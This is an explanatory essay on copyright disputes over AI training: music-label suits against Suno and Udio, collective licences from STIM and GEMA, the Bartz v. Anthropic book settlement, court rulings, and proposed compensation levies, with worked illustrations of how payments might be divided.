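Suno and Udio sell AI tools that generate complete songs from written descriptions. The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both firms in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both firms the following month. Universal and Warner also agreed to license music for new models.

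Suno released v6, its first models under these licences, on 9 September 2026. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) presented them as the first result of Warner's settlement. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) adds that Suno also has licences from the music company BMG and from Believe, whose TuneCore service distributes music for independent artists. The licensors receive a share of Suno's revenue from the start, but the companies have not disclosed its size.

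Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, says v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony and combines licensed music with data on what users prefer. Universal and Sony dispute this in a lawsuit filed on 18 September, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Their complaint lists 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors, 2026, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*). American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work copied wilfully, and normally at least $750. If a court counted every recording as a separate work and the labels won on all of them, Suno would owe between $45 million and $9 billion. That risk gives a company good reason to buy a licence, even if it thinks it would probably win.

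The labels decide how much of Suno's money to pass on to artists. When Warner settled, it promised artists and songwriters control over whether AI songs could use their names, voices and compositions, but not their recordings, which record companies usually own. Featured artists will presumably receive whatever royalty their existing contracts provide. If a label credits $100 of AI income to a singer with a 20 per cent royalty, she earns $20, but if she still owes the label for her advance, the $20 only reduces her debt. A violinist hired for one session has no such royalty. The AFM's lawsuit against Universal and Warner is partly about whether session players should share in this income.

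Songwriters need a separate agreement because a song and a recording of it have separate copyrights. In October 2026 the music publisher Reservoir sued Suno over more than 1,050 songs, including some by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna, and sued the AI company Anthropic on the same day (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell*, 2026). Groups that own rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued Suno soon afterwards (Chen, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, 2026). Suno may therefore have to pay twice for one track, once for the recording and once for the song.

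### Collective licences for songwriters

A developer that wants to train on a million songs cannot negotiate with every writer. In September 2025 the Swedish collecting society STIM began offering a single licence for AI training, and Songfox, a Stockholm start-up, was the first company to buy it. Licensees pay when they use the songs for training and later pay a share of their revenue. STIM's members can choose whether to take part. The licence also requires tracing software from the company Sureel, which estimates which songs influenced each AI track.

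The German society GEMA had published its price a year earlier. It asks for 30 per cent of a developer's net income from generated music, with a minimum fee, plus a further share when people later use the generated songs. The record companies' 1943 royalty was only 0.7 per cent of the price of a cheap record, but the AFM could enforce it by refusing to record. GEMA has had to persuade courts that developers need its licence, and it sued OpenAI in 2024 and Suno in 2025.

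Even 30 per cent may not come to much for each writer. A developer with a net income of €10 million would owe GEMA €3 million. If GEMA divided this equally among its roughly 100,000 members, each would receive €30 before costs. But societies pay more to writers whose songs get more use, so most members would probably receive less.

STIM and GEMA represent songwriters, composers and publishers. Performers receive nothing from these licences unless they also write:

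| | Record label's licence | STIM or GEMA licence |
|---|---|---|
| Songwriter | Only if the deal also covers the song | A share, through the society |
| Featured artist | Depends on the artist's contract with the label | Nothing for performing |
| Session player | In dispute between the AFM and the labels | Nothing for performing |
| Musician who lost work but is not in the catalogue | Nothing | Nothing |

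### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest payment so far went to book copyright holders. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites and also bought and scanned printed ones. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that fair use did not cover the pirated copies Anthropic kept. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. A lawyer for the authors called it the "largest known copyright recovery in history", according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

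Anthropic paid because of the piracy. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought one copy of each book for $20 and scanned it would have owed the authors nothing more. The settlement of about $3,000 a book is therefore poor evidence of what training on a book is worth. Voluntary deals are a better guide. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per title, half of a $5,000 fee, to let an AI company train on their books for three years.

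The settlement left open whether other developers may train on books without permission. Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that Alsup let the three authors represent others only on the piracy claims, so his ruling on training binds only those three. The settlement ended claims about past use of the listed books, but it gave Anthropic no licence for future use and left authors free to sue if Claude reproduces their text.

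To qualify for the settlement, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and Anthropic had to have downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries. The book also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either within three months of publication or before the download. Only 482,460 works met these conditions. Foreign authors could claim, but they were less likely to have registered their books, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* points out. Some American authors missed out because their publishers had failed to register the copyright. Macmillan offered to compensate its authors for this mistake.

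The owners of 440,490 works claimed, or 91.3 per cent, whereas typical class actions attract claims from around 10 per cent. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan, who subtracted legal fees and other costs of $122.5 million:

($1,500 million − $122.5 million) ÷ 440,490 = about $3,127 per work.

An author who owns all the rights, for example because they have returned from the publisher, can claim the whole amount. Otherwise the publisher normally receives half, which leaves about $1,564 for the author, or $782 each for two co-authors. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million. Many authors resented the split because they had written the books, but the publishers' legal claim was sound. An author who grants exclusive publishing rights gives the publisher legal ownership of them, and many contracts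 already divide copyright damages equally.

The settlement money arrived faster than anything the theatre musicians received from the record companies. Anthropic downloaded the two libraries in 2021 and 2022, and the first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site. The first instalment was $2,203.56 per work, about 70 per cent of the total. Anthropic had to pay in the rest within 30 days of its stock-market flotation, which took place that month. But the settlement is a one-off, so a novelist whose sales fall every year because of competition from AI will not receive another $1,564 next year. A novelist whose books Anthropic never downloaded receives nothing.

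Three law firms brought two appeals over fees, and one class member appealed over the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. About 100 authors and publishers opted out of the settlement and brought their own lawsuits, hoping for more than $3,000 a book.

### What courts have decided about training

American judges still disagree about whether training is fair use. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, despite his concern about competition from AI-generated books. Contreras (2026), a law professor, reads the decision as saying that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won only because the authors' lawyers argued the case badly.

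In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions in its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, because it served much the same purpose as Westlaw's and Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

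Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision for misapplying the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, as may be true of a point of law. The court stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test how far its reasoning extends. The decision seems most useful to record companies, because a music generator trained on their recordings sells music, as they do. The comparison is weaker for a novelist suing the maker of a chatbot that people mostly use for things other than fiction.

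Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on their song lyrics. Anthropic argues that it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, and that users are responsible if Claude reproduces any lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). The publishers reply that if Anthropic has no particular need for their lyrics, it cannot justify copying them (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). At a hearing on 21 October the judge seemed open to a fair-use defence (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In November a federal judge in California dismissed separate claims over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers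 amend them (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). A group of combined cases against OpenAI was moving more slowly, with the last written arguments on fair use due on 6 November (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit*, 2026).

Since 2019 the European Union has allowed companies to copy works for automated analysis, known as text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved the right in a form that software can read. Developers argue that this exception covers training. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI because OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and could repeat them. The court treated the stored lyrics as copies that the exception did not cover. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* that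 GEMA's case against Suno also led to a judgment in Munich, which Suno disputes and may appeal.

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in a case brought by Getty Images, a picture agency, against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, which had apparently taken place outside Britain. In December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", according to Press Gazette. It was also pursuing a similar case in the United States.

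These rulings do not directly conflict, since the Munich case concerned lyrics that a model could repeat and the London case concerned pictures that the model did not contain. But they favour owners whose works a model can reproduce. An illustrator whose clients now use AI pictures in a style similar to hers has a much weaker claim, even if the developer trained on her work.

### Proposals for a compulsory payment

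A compulsory licence would let developers train on works without asking, but require them to pay. A working paper from India's industry department proposed one in December 2025 that creators could not refuse. Once developers began to earn money from a model trained on copyrighted works, they would owe a percentage of their worldwide revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. One central organisation would collect the money and pass it to creators through their collecting societies.

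The government had promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that it still did not exist. In July, the Delhi High Court had refused, in an interim order, to stop OpenAI from operating ChatGPT in India while a news agency, ANI, pursued a copyright case against the company. According to Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court disagreed with the department's paper and thought that developers could not afford to buy licences from many sources. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the ruling a narrow escape for OpenAI and the first in India to consider whether training infringes copyright. The court's worry about many separate licences is nevertheless an argument for the department's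 plan, under which a developer would make one payment to one organisation.

Other governments have gone less far. In a non-binding resolution in March 2026, the European Parliament asked for better payment for creators but rejected a single licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. The same month, after fierce opposition from creators, Britain's government dropped its preference for letting developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out, but it did not propose a levy instead. Australia ruled out a free exception for training in October 2025 and asked an advisory group to consider paid collective licences. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would make developers pay for training, but the bill also needed the lower house's approval.

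Legal scholars have proposed levies that would pay quite different recipients. Geiger and Iaia (2024), in *The forgotten creator*, would replace creators' power to refuse the use of their work in training with a legal right to payment. Their proposal is close to India's plan and would pay contributors. Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, would let copyright owners opt out and charge developers a levy for the remaining works.

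Senftleben (2023), in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, proposes a levy on what models produce instead of on what developers copy. He argues that AI output takes work from human authors, so the companies that supply it should help support them. Collecting societies would receive the money and could spend it through their social and cultural funds. Of the three approaches, this is the closest to Petrillo's royalty fund. The levy would also apply to a model trained entirely on licensed works or on books too old for copyright, since a translator can lose clients to such a model just as easily as to any other. A developer could not avoid the levy by training abroad if it sold the output in a country that had one.

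### Objections from creators and developers

Many creators dislike compulsory licences because they want the right to refuse. A songwriter may not want a machine to imitate her, however much she is paid, and an owner who can refuse can also hold out for more money. Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) takes this view of journalism and warns developers not to read too much into the Delhi court's interim order. The European Parliament's rejection of a flat fee reflects similar concerns.

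Most individual creators, though, gain less from the power to refuse than they might expect. Their label or publisher often holds the rights and makes the decision. When creators hold their own rights, a developer can usually manage without any one of them, so it has no reason to offer much. Refusal helps owners of large catalogues, such as Universal, far more than it helps an unknown illustrator. She would probably do better under a compulsory payment, although she would still have to accept training she opposed. Pasquale and Sun's combination of an opt-out and a levy would meet both concerns, provided developers could find and respect every opt-out.

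Developers object that a levy would charge them for something courts may decide they can do for free. India's technology trade body, Nasscom, opposed the department's plan and asked for an exception letting developers mine lawfully accessible works. A levy on revenue would also cover income that has little to do with the arts, such as sales of coding tools, and a company would owe it even while losing money. Developers that give their models away have no sales revenue to charge, so customers could switch to free models that displace just as many creators.

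These are good arguments for a low rate. A levy of 1 per cent would add 20 cents to a $20 monthly subscription, which few customers would go to much trouble to avoid. Record companies kept paying their small royalty, while most television producers avoided Petrillo's 5 per cent charge. The complaint about unrelated income is harder to answer. If legislators charged only revenue from text, images and music that compete with creators' work, somebody would have to decide which uses compete.

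### Tracing an output to the works behind it

Training does not record which songs contributed to each AI song, because all the works adjust the same model parameters. Such a record would leave creators with less to argue about. Resemblance is an unreliable guide to contribution, since a new song can resemble one that the model learned little from and draw a good deal on songs that it does not resemble.

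One way to measure a work's contribution is to retrain the model without it and see how much worse the result is. This gives misleading answers when works can replace each other. Suppose two composers write similar music. A model trained on neither scores 0 for quality, a model trained on only one scores 6, and a model trained on both scores 8. Removing either composer lowers the score by only 2, so this method credits the two with a total of 4 points, half of what they added together.

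Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed using the Shapley value instead. This is a method from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which people could join. The first composer to join adds 6 points and the second adds 2, and each composer comes first in half of the possible orders:

(6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4 points each.

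The two shares now add up to 8, the full value. The same reasoning applies to a developer's claim that it does not need any particular song. That may be true of each song separately, but the developer could not build the model if it had none of them.

The drawback is that an exact calculation needs a separate model for every possible combination of owners. Two owners make four combinations (including neither), ten make 1,024, and twenty make more than a million. No developer would train a million large models to divide a royalty, so anyone who uses the method has to estimate. The kind of tracing software that STIM requires also produces estimates, and a songwriter who thinks her share is too low has no practical way to check it.

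A fund can avoid the problem by using a simpler rule. The AFM's Special Payments Fund, for example, bases payments on musicians' recent recording wages. An AI fund could base them on past sales or publications. That rule would be cheap to apply and easy to check, but it would send most of the money to people who were already successful.

### A levy worked through

Without individual tracing, and with equal shares, a levy's value to each person depends on three numbers:

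payment per person = levy rate × revenue ÷ number of eligible people

The following figures are purely illustrative. If AI companies had combined revenue of $50 billion a year, a levy of 1 per cent would raise:

1% × $50 billion = $500 million a year.

Before administrative costs, the fund could divide this in several ways:

| Who is eligible | People | Payment each |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors, whose works developers used for training | 1,000,000 | $500 |
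| Displaced workers | 50,000 | $10,000 |
| Half of the money to each group | 1,000,000 and 50,000 | $250 and $5,000 |

The companies pay the same amount in both rows, but a displaced worker in the second row receives 20 times as much as a contributor in the first. If each displaced worker has lost $20,000 a year, the payment in the second row replaces half of that loss. The payment in the first row replaces one-fortieth of it for a displaced worker who is also a contributor.

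The two groups would overlap, but a fund for contributors would still pay little of its money to displaced workers. If 30,000 of the 50,000 displaced workers had also contributed to training, they would receive $500 each. That is $15 million in total, or 3 per cent of the fund, and the other 20,000 would receive nothing.

Contributors are also hard to count. A million may be far too low if everyone who has posted a photograph or a paragraph online qualifies. With 100 million contributors, each would receive $5, and sending the money could cost more than that. A fund could pay only for registered works, as the Anthropic settlement did, but it would then exclude people who had never heard of the rule or whose publishers had not registered their work. Publishers and record companies would take a large part of the money if the fund paid the owners of works instead of their creators.

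Displaced workers are harder to identify, since most freelancers have no dismissal date. Suppose the fund pays anyone whose income from creative work has fallen by a third, and all 50,000 people displaced by AI qualify. In a field with millions of freelancers, another 200,000 might have lost as much because of illness, a lost client or a weak economy. The fund would pay 250,000 people $2,000 each, and four-fifths of the money would go to people whose losses had nothing to do with AI.

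A stricter test that required applicants to prove AI had caused their losses would exclude many of the 200,000 who weren't displaced, but it would also exclude an illustrator whose clients had stopped calling. If half of the displaced workers and a tenth of the others passed, the fund would pay 45,000 people about $11,100 each, and 25,000 displaced workers would get nothing.
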